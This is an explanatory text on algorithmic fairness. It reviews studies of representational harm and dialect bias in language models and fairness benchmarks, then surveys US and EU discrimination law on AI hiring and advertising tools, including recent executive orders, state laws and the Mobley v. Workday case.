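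### Harms of allocation and representation

In 2017 the AI researcher Kate Crawford distinguished two kinds of harm, and Madaio and colleagues use the distinction to explain what ordinary fairness metrics leave out. An allocational harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a loan. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that lowers its standing, even if no one loses a loan or a job. Google Photos caused a representational harm when it labeled Black people's faces as gorillas.

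In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) adopt a list of six representational harms. The most relevant here are stereotyping, erasure (leaving a group out) and demeaning portrayal. The others are alienating people, denying them the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as natural and fixed. A single output can cause several of these harms. A youth conference organizer interviewed for *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* found that ChatGPT's captions for the event used slang that would offend Black young people.

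Representation can also affect allocation, since people use chatbots to write biographies and letters of recommendation. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) measured how much of a text's language is agentic, presenting someone as a leader or achiever, and how much is communal, presenting them as warm or helpful. In biographies by one Mistral model, the agentic share was 60.7% for white men, 55.0% for white women, 56.1% for Black men and 52.0% for Black women. The interaction contrast is only +1.6 points, so Black women's low figure is roughly what you get by adding the separate gaps by race and sex. It is unclear whether such gaps affect who gets a job. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* acknowledges that reviewers may not notice subtle differences in wording, or may not act on them.

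### Who appears in generated stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, asked five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, for very short stories about Americans. *Nature Communications* published a later version in 2026. The prompts covered 50 everyday situations at school, at work and in relationships. Each situation had a neutral prompt, such as one about a student who excels in science, and a prompt with unequal roles, such as one about a star student who mentors a struggling one. The prompts did not specify anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, for a total of 500,000.

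The researchers estimated race from first names, mainly using the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters. About 75% of the voters named Sarah are white, for example, so each Sarah counts as three quarters of a white character. They then calculated two ratios:

representation ratio = a group's share of characters ÷ its share of the US population

subordination ratio = a group's share of subordinate characters ÷ its share of dominant characters.

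In the neutral stories, between 71% and 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the population. Every other racial group appeared less often than its share of the population. Characters with Middle Eastern or North African names appeared in work stories at about a fifth of the expected rate. More than 97% of the romantic couples were a man and a woman. These results depend on treating the census as the right baseline, which is a moral choice. A publisher of children's books might reasonably want small minorities to appear more often than their share of the census.

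Some of the missing groups appeared once a story had a subordinate role to fill. These are the counts for six names in the school stories, for all five models together:

| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
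| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |

A character named Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of the 75,000 stories with unequal roles and the star in 0.5%. An audit by sex alone would miss this, because female characters in the school stories were generally more likely to be stars. Roles also varied by setting. A character named Priya was more often a star than a struggling student at school, but at work she was the subordinate character 490 times and never the dominant one.

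The choice of measure affects which name seems worst off. Juan was 184 times as likely to be struggling as to be a star, compared with 37 times for Maria, but readers would meet a struggling Maria six times as often as a struggling Juan. The largest ratios also depend on very few star students. In a 2025 summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star once. Two more stars named Juan would have cut that ratio to 460, so its exact size means little, although the direction of the result is not in doubt.

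Counting roles does not show how the stories explain those roles. Shieh and colleagues also read a sample of the stories and coded recurring stereotypes, such as the "perpetual foreigner". In one story, Maria has recently moved from Mexico and struggles in Spanish class until a classmate named John tutors her, even though Spanish is her first language.

The prompts may have encouraged this. In "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", the word "American" describes only the star, which could imply that the other student is foreign. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by generating 292,500 stories with a later model, GPT-4.1 Nano, varying the dominant character's nationality across 195 countries. Only 172 stories gave another character a different nationality, always in the subordinate role. This happened in 21 of the 1,500 stories about Americans (1.4%), compared with about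 0.05% of the stories for all other countries. Naming a nationality does not usually produce a foreign subordinate, so the pattern seems to be specific to stories about the United States.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that changing the model made little difference, because the 1.4% is close to the 1.8% they found in the older stories. However, half of the older stories were neutral and had no subordinate role. Among those with unequal roles, the rate was about 3.6%, so the drop to 1.4% was more than half. The newer model may be less biased, or the new wording ("from the United States" instead of "American") may have lowered the rate.

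### Dialect prejudice

A model can also respond to the race of the person writing to it, even if nobody mentions race. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 by adapting a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what kind of person would say them. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, such as laziness, and were also biased in their judgments about employability and criminality.

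*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race, but still judged them harshly when only the dialect suggested it. Training had made the models more polite about race without removing the prejudice.

Later models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 35 pairs of texts that had the same content in the two dialects. Each model answered yes or no to questions about the text or its writer. The table gives the average change in "yes" answers when the text was in African American English:

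| Judgment | Change in percentage points | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

In a separate test with names, all 19 models rated people with Black-associated names slightly more hireable than people with white-associated names, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to detect. An audit that varied only names, as most résumé audits do, could therefore make a model appear to favor Black applicants even though it would penalize many of them for how they write.

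The largest gap, in ratings of professionalism, is the most open to dispute, because a low rating may reflect what employers expect rather than endorse it. Törnberg replies that African American English is fully rule-governed and that the penalty has no linguistic basis. The gaps for intelligence and anger are smaller but harder to excuse, because those ratings concern the writer. The study used few texts, and Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not resemble what people write.

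Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, avoided that problem by using 2,019 real tweets, which crowdworkers had translated into standard English. Three models rated each version on 12 traits. The gaps between the two versions' ratings were larger when a model was given both together than when it rated them separately, which is a concern for employers who ask a model to rank candidates. Naming the dialect widened the gaps further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 findings, but naming a dialect in a prompt differs from naming a race, and developers may have trained models to respond carefully only when a race is named.

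They also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gaps on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them.

### An accuracy gap or a language norm

Software that detects toxic language flags harmless messages as toxic more often when they are in African American English than when they are in standard English. A conventional audit would report this as an accuracy gap, and the developer might collect more examples of the dialect. Madaio and colleagues accept that criticism but think it is incomplete. They give a structural explanation, in which the error follows from a long-standing belief that one variety of English is normal and the other ungrammatical or inappropriate, and the software helps maintain that belief.

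This reading leads an auditor to check how messages were labeled and what happens after an error. If the people who labeled messages as toxic share the prejudice, an error rate based on their labels will not reveal it. Errors can also have unequal consequences. Some US schools scan students' messages for signs of violence, and a false alarm can lead to a disciplinary record. Suppose a detector flags 5% of harmless messages in each dialect, but staff discipline one in five of the flagged students who write in African American English and one in ten of the others. The error rates are equal, but students who write in African American English are twice as likely to be punished for a harmless message.

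The make-up of training data also supports a structural explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American English accounts for between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major data sets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on average with texts in the dialect. More data, the conventional remedy, could still help with both problems.

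### Difference awareness

The correct answer sometimes differs between groups, although all the tests so far treat such a difference as a warning sign. US law on compulsory military service applies only to men, and an employer that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

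They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are descriptive, meaning that facts or law determine the answer, and cover religious populations, the make-up of occupations, lawful different treatment and grounds for asylum. The other four are normative, meaning that the answer depends on a stated value. In two of these, the model chooses which of two remarks or assumptions about people would be more harmful. In the others, it identifies which groups need more representation in an occupation, or who should avoid wearing or doing something from another culture.

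In each benchmark, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. Let A be the number of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the right group, and F the number of the second kind on which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

DiffAware = A ÷ 1,000, and CtxtAware = A ÷ (A + F).

DiffAware measures how many real differences the model recognizes, and CtxtAware measures whether it distinguishes between groups only when it should. If A is 600 and F is 200, the scores are 0.60 and 0.75. Random guessing scores about a third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" gets every sameness question right but scores zero on DiffAware.

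CtxtAware excludes cases where a difference exists but the model picks the wrong group. These mistakes lower DiffAware, so an auditor needs both scores.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Prompts that told a model to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was when given such a prompt.

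*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers the explanation that models may have learned about group differences but default to equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and judge its relevance at the same time. Its two-stage prompt asks a model to identify the relevant differences first and then decide. This improved results on four benchmarks with ten models, which suggests that the models often already had the knowledge they needed. But prompting a model to look for differences could also lead it to invent them, so an auditor should separately check the sameness questions, where equal treatment is correct.

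### The risk of inviting stereotypes

Critics can object that a model trained to treat groups differently will do so where it should not. A model that has learned to take religion into account in asylum cases might also consider it when recommending a tenant. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give this objection some support, since prompts that encouraged difference awareness could raise DiffAware but made CtxtAware worse.

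Wang and colleagues agree that treating groups differently in the wrong setting is unfair discrimination and makes group differences seem fixed. They argue that a model has to learn when a difference matters, so half of their questions penalize models for needless distinctions. They suggest looking up facts for the descriptive questions and giving models more human guidance on the normative ones. They point to Rawls's concern for the worst-off group as a general guide.

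This answer is convincing for the descriptive questions, since a model that gets the law on religious accommodation wrong is not fairer because it makes the same mistake for everyone. The answer is less convincing for the normative questions. One is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, and the benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action may know how underrepresented Black analysts are and still answer "neither", so the score combines awareness of a difference with agreement about what to do. The issue is also politically sensitive now that US federal rules address the content of model outputs. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they accept and not to average all eight, which makes the disagreement visible but does not resolve it.

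The benchmarks also combine questions about race, sex, religion and other attributes in one score, so they do not show whether a model recognizes differences that affect a particular group, let alone a group defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women.

### Scoring open-ended text

An auditor of generated text has to decide whether the answers for two groups should match before checking whether they do. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* separated these steps. Human graders compared pairs of answers about patients with different identities and judged that in 91% of pairs, the two answers should not have differed. The graders did not differ significantly in how often they said this, but that does not show they agreed on individual pairs, because two graders can reach the same percentage by choosing different pairs.

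Models are good at the factual part of the scoring, such as identifying each character's role. Shieh and colleagues trained a model on 150 hand-labeled stories and checked it against 4,600 others. The names and genders it extracted were correct about 98% of the time, and it found at least 97% of those present. Nguyen and colleagues needed a trained model to identify whose nationality a story mentioned, because a word like "Mexican" might describe the food. For subordinate characters, a simple word search was right only 59% of the time, while their model was right 98% of the time.

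Scoring whether a portrayal is demeaning is harder. Nguyen and colleagues had several authors code the stereotypes and discuss each dispute until they agreed. This produces usable labels but does not show how often people would agree independently. Auditors can avoid some of these judgments by measuring the text itself. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) compared how similar ChatGPT's texts about each group were to one another and found that ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than it did white Americans. But the results of such measures can depend on the prompt. In *What's in a Name?*, a study of ChatGPT's recommendation letters, rewording the request sometimes reversed the direction of the gender gap, so an auditor should use many prompts.

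Using a model to judge portrayals is cheaper than using people, but the models in Törnberg's experiment rated the same content as angrier and more toxic when it was written in African American English. An auditor who used one of them to look for hostile language could mistake the model's prejudice for a fault in the text.

The usual safeguard is to compare the model's ratings with human ratings on a small sample, which Törnberg considers unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose a model agrees with people on 95% of texts in standard English but only 65% of texts in African American English. If one text in 20 is in African American English, overall agreement is still 93.5%, and a sample of 100 texts would include only about five such texts. Before relying on a model's scores, auditors can test it more directly by giving it matched texts in the two dialects, or the same story with the names swapped.

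## Structural claims in discrimination law

Claims of disparate impact and indirect discrimination do not require a biased decision-maker, so they can address some structural disadvantage. But a court decides a claim against a particular defendant over a particular practice. Structural discrimination results from the combined actions of many institutions, so a claimant can lose even when the injustice they describe is real.

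### The tests, step by step

| Step | US employment law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | The worker identifies a particular practice. | The claimant identifies an apparently neutral rule, criterion or practice. |
| Disadvantage | The worker shows that the practice causes a disparate impact. | The claimant shows that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. | The defendant shows a legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means. |
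| Less harmful alternative | The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative. | This is part of the previous step, because a measure is not necessary if a milder one would work as well. |

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The US Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough, and that the workers had to identify the hiring practices responsible. Congress overrode another part of the ruling in 1991 but kept this requirement. An AI screening tool is easier to single out than a company's hiring habits. The 1991 act lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis, which should help workers challenge a model that combines hundreds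 of inputs. But workers cannot challenge a housing market or a school system this way, because neither is an employer's practice.

Courts and governments disagree most about causation. In *Griggs*, the diploma requirement excluded Black workers largely because segregated schools had given them an inferior education. Duke Power did not run the schools, but the US Supreme Court held it responsible for turning their discrimination into a barrier to jobs. The UK Supreme Court was more explicit in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a test before promotion, and older and ethnic-minority candidates passed less often, but nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference, and that the cause of a group's disadvantage need not be unlawful or under the employer's control. On this approach, the law covers structural disadvantage whenever an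 unjustified practice passes it on.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a narrower view in its June 2026 opinion, which would require workers to prove that the practice itself, and "not external factors or other employer practices", caused the disparity. If schooling counts as an external factor, the workers in *Griggs* should have lost. The opinion avoids that conclusion by stressing the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. Those facts are strong evidence of intent, but the Supreme Court did not rely on intent. It said that good intent does not redeem a practice that works as a "built-in headwind" for minority workers.

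The choice of comparison group also determines how much structural discrimination a court considers. US courts generally compare people who applied for a job or were qualified for it, which leaves out people who couldn't qualify because of earlier discrimination. The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a wider comparison in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters at least six meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and within easy reach elsewhere. The court compared residents of the district with residents of other areas, and it let a shopkeeper who was not Roma bring the claim. A disadvantage tied to a place can therefore count as ethnic discrimination, although the court left the final decision in the case to a Bulgarian judge.

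Justification is often the hardest step for a structural claim. Suppose the second group's applicants sue the mortgage lender described earlier, which approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. The impact ratio of 0.50 is strong evidence of disadvantage. The lender replies that avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim and that its model is equally accurate for both groups. The applicants then propose the alternative of counting records of regular rent payments. Suppose this would identify 20 people in the first group and 35 in the second, half of those the lender wrongly refuses, at no extra cost. The applicants should win. Approval rates would rise to 62% and 33.5%, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 28.5.

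The remaining gap reflects differences in wealth that the model measures accurately. A court could order the lender to use rent records, but not to undo decades of housing exclusion by other institutions. The same difficulty arises with systemic rejection, because no single employer is responsible for the overall result.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell consider which fairness metrics suit the aims of EU discrimination law. They call a metric bias-preserving if a system that perfectly predicted the recorded outcomes would always pass, because that system would reproduce whatever inequality the records contain. Equalized odds and calibration are bias-preserving. Metrics that a perfect system could fail are bias-transforming, and demographic parity is the main example. A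 perfect version of the mortgage model would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity, because it would still approve more of the first group.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which includes dismantling existing inequality as well as avoiding new harm. They conclude that bias-preserving metrics are a poor default for important decisions when the records reflect past injustice, and that anyone who uses one should justify the choice. They favor conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals. In the lender's data, the second group accounts for 64% of refusals and 33% of approvals. The auditor repeats the comparison among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as income, and gives the results to a court as evidence, without setting a threshold for passing.

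The labels are open to criticism because they assume that differences in the records are bias, which is the point in dispute. Equalized odds preserves these differences whether they result from injustice or, as with the older and younger borrowers, mostly from age. A system can also satisfy a bias-preserving metric without preserving the differences. For example, a lender that approved everyone would satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity.

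Bias-transforming metrics may not reduce the underlying inequality. They change who gets a loan today, but if the extra borrowers default, that inequality can grow, as in Zhang and Hosoi's model. The legal argument for these metrics is also limited, because EU law permits some unequal results if the defendant can justify them, and the Court of Justice has restricted measures that automatically favor one group. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. A developer who equalized approval rates by setting a lower threshold for one group could therefore face a claim of direct discrimination.

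Hilde Weerts and colleagues objected more broadly in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that satisfying a metric cannot settle whether a system is lawful, because courts weigh the aim, the context and the alternatives in each case. This objection applies less to conditional demographic disparity, which Wachter and colleagues offer only as evidence. But the result can still depend on which conditions the auditor chooses. At the invented university with two departments, the disparity between men and women disappears once the auditor compares people who applied to the same department.

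### US federal policy since 2025

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. It told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, it also pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing rulings based on disparate impact. The order could not repeal disparate-impact liability in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

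The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 reinterprets that statute. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. Disparate impact should serve only as a way to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination. Besides the stricter rule on causation, the opinion makes two changes to the test:

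- Business necessity becomes easy to show. An employer needs only a rational connection between the practice and a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related.
- The worker must prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claim fails.

Under these rules, the invented hiring tool would probably be safe from liability despite its ratio of 0.727 for Black women, as long as its criteria were plausibly linked to the job. The mortgage applicants' proposal to use rent records would fail under a similar standard if the lender could plausibly claim that collecting them would cost more.

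One passage of the opinion comes close to naming structural discrimination. EEOC regulations on affirmative action had advised employers to consider circumstances that might result from "discrimination by other persons or institutions". The Office of Legal Counsel objected that this advice ignores the need to prove that the employer's own practice caused the disparity. The EEOC has since rescinded its affirmative-action guidance, but the law firm Husch Blackwell notes that the rescission does not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans.

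The federal personnel office, OPM, followed by removing references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. In October 2026, the EEOC sent its planned withdrawal of disparate-impact guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The same month, it voted to rescind 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Criminal-record checks are a clear example of employers passing on disparities that can begin with policing.

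The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. Workers can still bring private claims under Title VII, and federal judges must apply the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions. The opinion does not address age discrimination, on the grounds that age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race.

### The case against disparate-impact liability

Opponents argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers toward quotas. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says that the theory behind this liability treats differences in outcomes as a sign of discrimination and requires "race-oriented policies" to rebalance them. Senator Eric Schmitt told The Washington Times (2026) that such liability "forced employers to trade neutral standards for racial quotas".

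The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Firefighters who had done well sued and won. For the Office of Legal Counsel, the case shows that the mere threat of liability can lead an employer to discriminate, even when the feared claim would probably have failed.

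Opponents also object to the burden of proof. Almost any requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer may have to defend ordinary criteria at great expense. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" requirements in the Uniform Guidelines for documenting just one type of study that links a test to job performance. A small employer may find it cheaper to adjust its hiring by race than to conduct one.

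### The case for disparate-impact liability

Defenders reply that the law has never forbidden unequal results as such. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) stresses that an employer whose practice produces unequal results loses only if it cannot justify the practice or refuses a better one. Its example is an employer that rejects people with poor credit histories for jobs that have nothing to do with credit. This rule may exclude women and people of color more often, but dropping it benefits everyone it wrongly excludes and gives the employer a larger pool of capable applicants.

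Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson defend disparate impact doctrine on constitutional grounds in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the opinion wrongly describes Title VII as requiring racial proportionality, ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions, and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. In *Ricci*, a city did discriminate to avoid disparate impact liability, but it lost the case, which suggests that existing law already deters this response. Neither the opinion nor the abstract contains data on how often employers adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits.

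The main disagreement is about motive. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its critics see removing an unjustified barrier as equal treatment. Suppose the vendor of the invented hiring tool finds the ratio of 0.727 and drops an input that does not predict performance. The tool then selects 44% of Black women instead of 40%, the other subgroups' rates stay the same, and the ratio rises to 0.8. The critics would say the vendor has complied with the law, but under the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the reason for the change could make it unlawful even though the tool never uses race.

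*Ricci* gives the vendor some support if it makes the change before anyone applies. The Supreme Court said an employer may consider how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity, but objected to discarding results after candidates had relied on them. An audit before deployment is therefore legally safer than a correction afterwards. The risk may still discourage testing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking for unintentional bias. An employer that stops checking avoids an awkward record but remains exposed to private lawsuits.

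Both sides agree that disparate-impact law protects white people and men as well as minorities and women. Most theories of structural discrimination, by contrast, treat it as important which group suffered past injustice. A court that applies the same test to every group does not need to decide whose disadvantage is structural, and has no reason to treat structural disadvantage differently.

### The order on "woke AI"

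Another executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), addresses the concepts themselves. It governs federal purchases of large language models and describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI. Its definition of the phrase includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs," and the incorporation of "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism."

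These words come from the order's statement of purpose. Under the two principles in the operative part, models that agencies buy must be truthful and accurate, and they must be neutral tools that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not forbid a model from explaining intersectionality when asked, or anyone from auditing a model by subgroup.

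In purchasing guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. Vendors can largely comply by disclosing how they built and tested a model, and the order directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

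The order could still affect what vendors do with audit results. Shieh and colleagues found that white characters were overrepresented in neutral stories. If a developer retrained its model to match the census, it might call the change a correction for accuracy, while a federal buyer might call it manipulation of racial representation. The order sets no baseline for models to follow, so a vendor that sells to the government has a reason to leave such gaps uncorrected.

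### State laws

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differential treatment and impact. It would also have required annual impact assessments. The act never took effect. After industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026.

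Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies must instead tell people about automated decisions and explain them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). An explanation can help a rejected applicant correct a mistake in their file, but it reveals little about a pattern across thousands of people. Impact assessments were the part of the old law most likely to uncover structural effects.

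Colorado did not abandon discrimination claims altogether. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and the companies that use their systems cannot shift responsibility for such claims by contract. This matters when a vendor and an employer blame each other. Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) describes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

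New York strengthened disparate-impact law by amending its Human Rights Law to confirm that a neutral employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even without a discriminatory motive. The later steps of the analysis, on justification and alternatives, follow the federal test. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) warns that employers may argue that the federal government's constitutional objections also apply to such state laws. The 2025 executive order on disparate impact had already told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides those state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors.

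California's civil-rights regulations on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or defense. The quality, scope and recency of the testing matter, as does the employer's response to the results. An employer that tests carefully and acts on the results therefore improves its legal position in California, but acting on them could draw criticism from federal agencies.

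### Mobley v. Workday

Structural discrimination claims usually lack a single defendant, and a leading US lawsuit over AI hiring tools tests whether a vendor can be one. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed, reasoning that employers may have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent.

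In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 people joined. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). State claims could become more useful if federal courts adopt the Justice Department's reading of Title VII. The age claim is less vulnerable to that reading because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover it.

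The plaintiffs also asked the court to certify nationwide classes concerning race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026 and moved to break up the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

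Its main argument is that the applicants did not all face the same practice. The case concerns three features:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy.
- Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

Workday says two companies built these features with different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age collective.

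This argument has some force. In the pymetrics data, one vendor's tools treated the same group very differently from one position to the next. If Workday's features vary as much, an average across all its customers would prove little about any one of them. But breaking up the collective would leave thousands of people to sue separately, each with only their own rejections as evidence. Few could afford the experts and data needed to show a pattern. The court could reduce the problem by grouping applicants by feature and period.

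The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and the rulings so far concern only who can sue, on what grounds and as part of which group. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would address only the disadvantage that arises through Workday's software and would not remove the other barriers that keep older or Black applicants out of work.

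### Meta's job advertisements

In 2025, two European equality bodies found discrimination in how Facebook delivers job advertisements, a stage that audits of hiring tools do not cover. The campaign group Global Witness had bought job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. Facebook's system showed those for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Women's rights organizations took the evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta, in February. The French Defender of Rights reached a similar decision in October.

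Both bodies treated the delivery system as an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages one sex, and found that Meta had not justified it. Neither needed access to the algorithm. Under EU law, once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. The Court of Justice applied this principle in *Danfoss* (1989) to an employer whose pay system was so opaque that women could see only that they earned less on average. An output audit can supply the same kind of evidence about an opaque algorithm.

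The delivery of a job advertisement can skew who gets interviewed even when a screening tool selects men and women at the same rate. Suppose Facebook shows an advertisement to 900 men and 100 women, and a tenth of each group applies. An AI tool then selects half of the 90 men and half of the 10 women. The impact ratio is 1.000, so an audit of the tool would find nothing wrong, but the employer interviews 45 men and five women.

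The decisions also cover discrimination that has a structural cause. Men and women may click on different advertisements partly because of stereotypes about jobs, and a system that learns from those clicks can repeat the stereotypes. Meta did not create them, just as Duke Power did not run segregated schools, but the equality bodies still held Meta responsible for its part in repeating them. However, neither body can fine Meta, and their decisions do not bind the company as a court judgment would.

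### Impact assessments and positive duties

The laws described so far depend mostly on someone complaining after harm has occurred. Some European laws require institutions to look for problems beforehand, which is closer to Young's idea of forward-looking responsibility.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organizations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then notify the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, so they could use a high-risk hiring tool without making this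 assessment.

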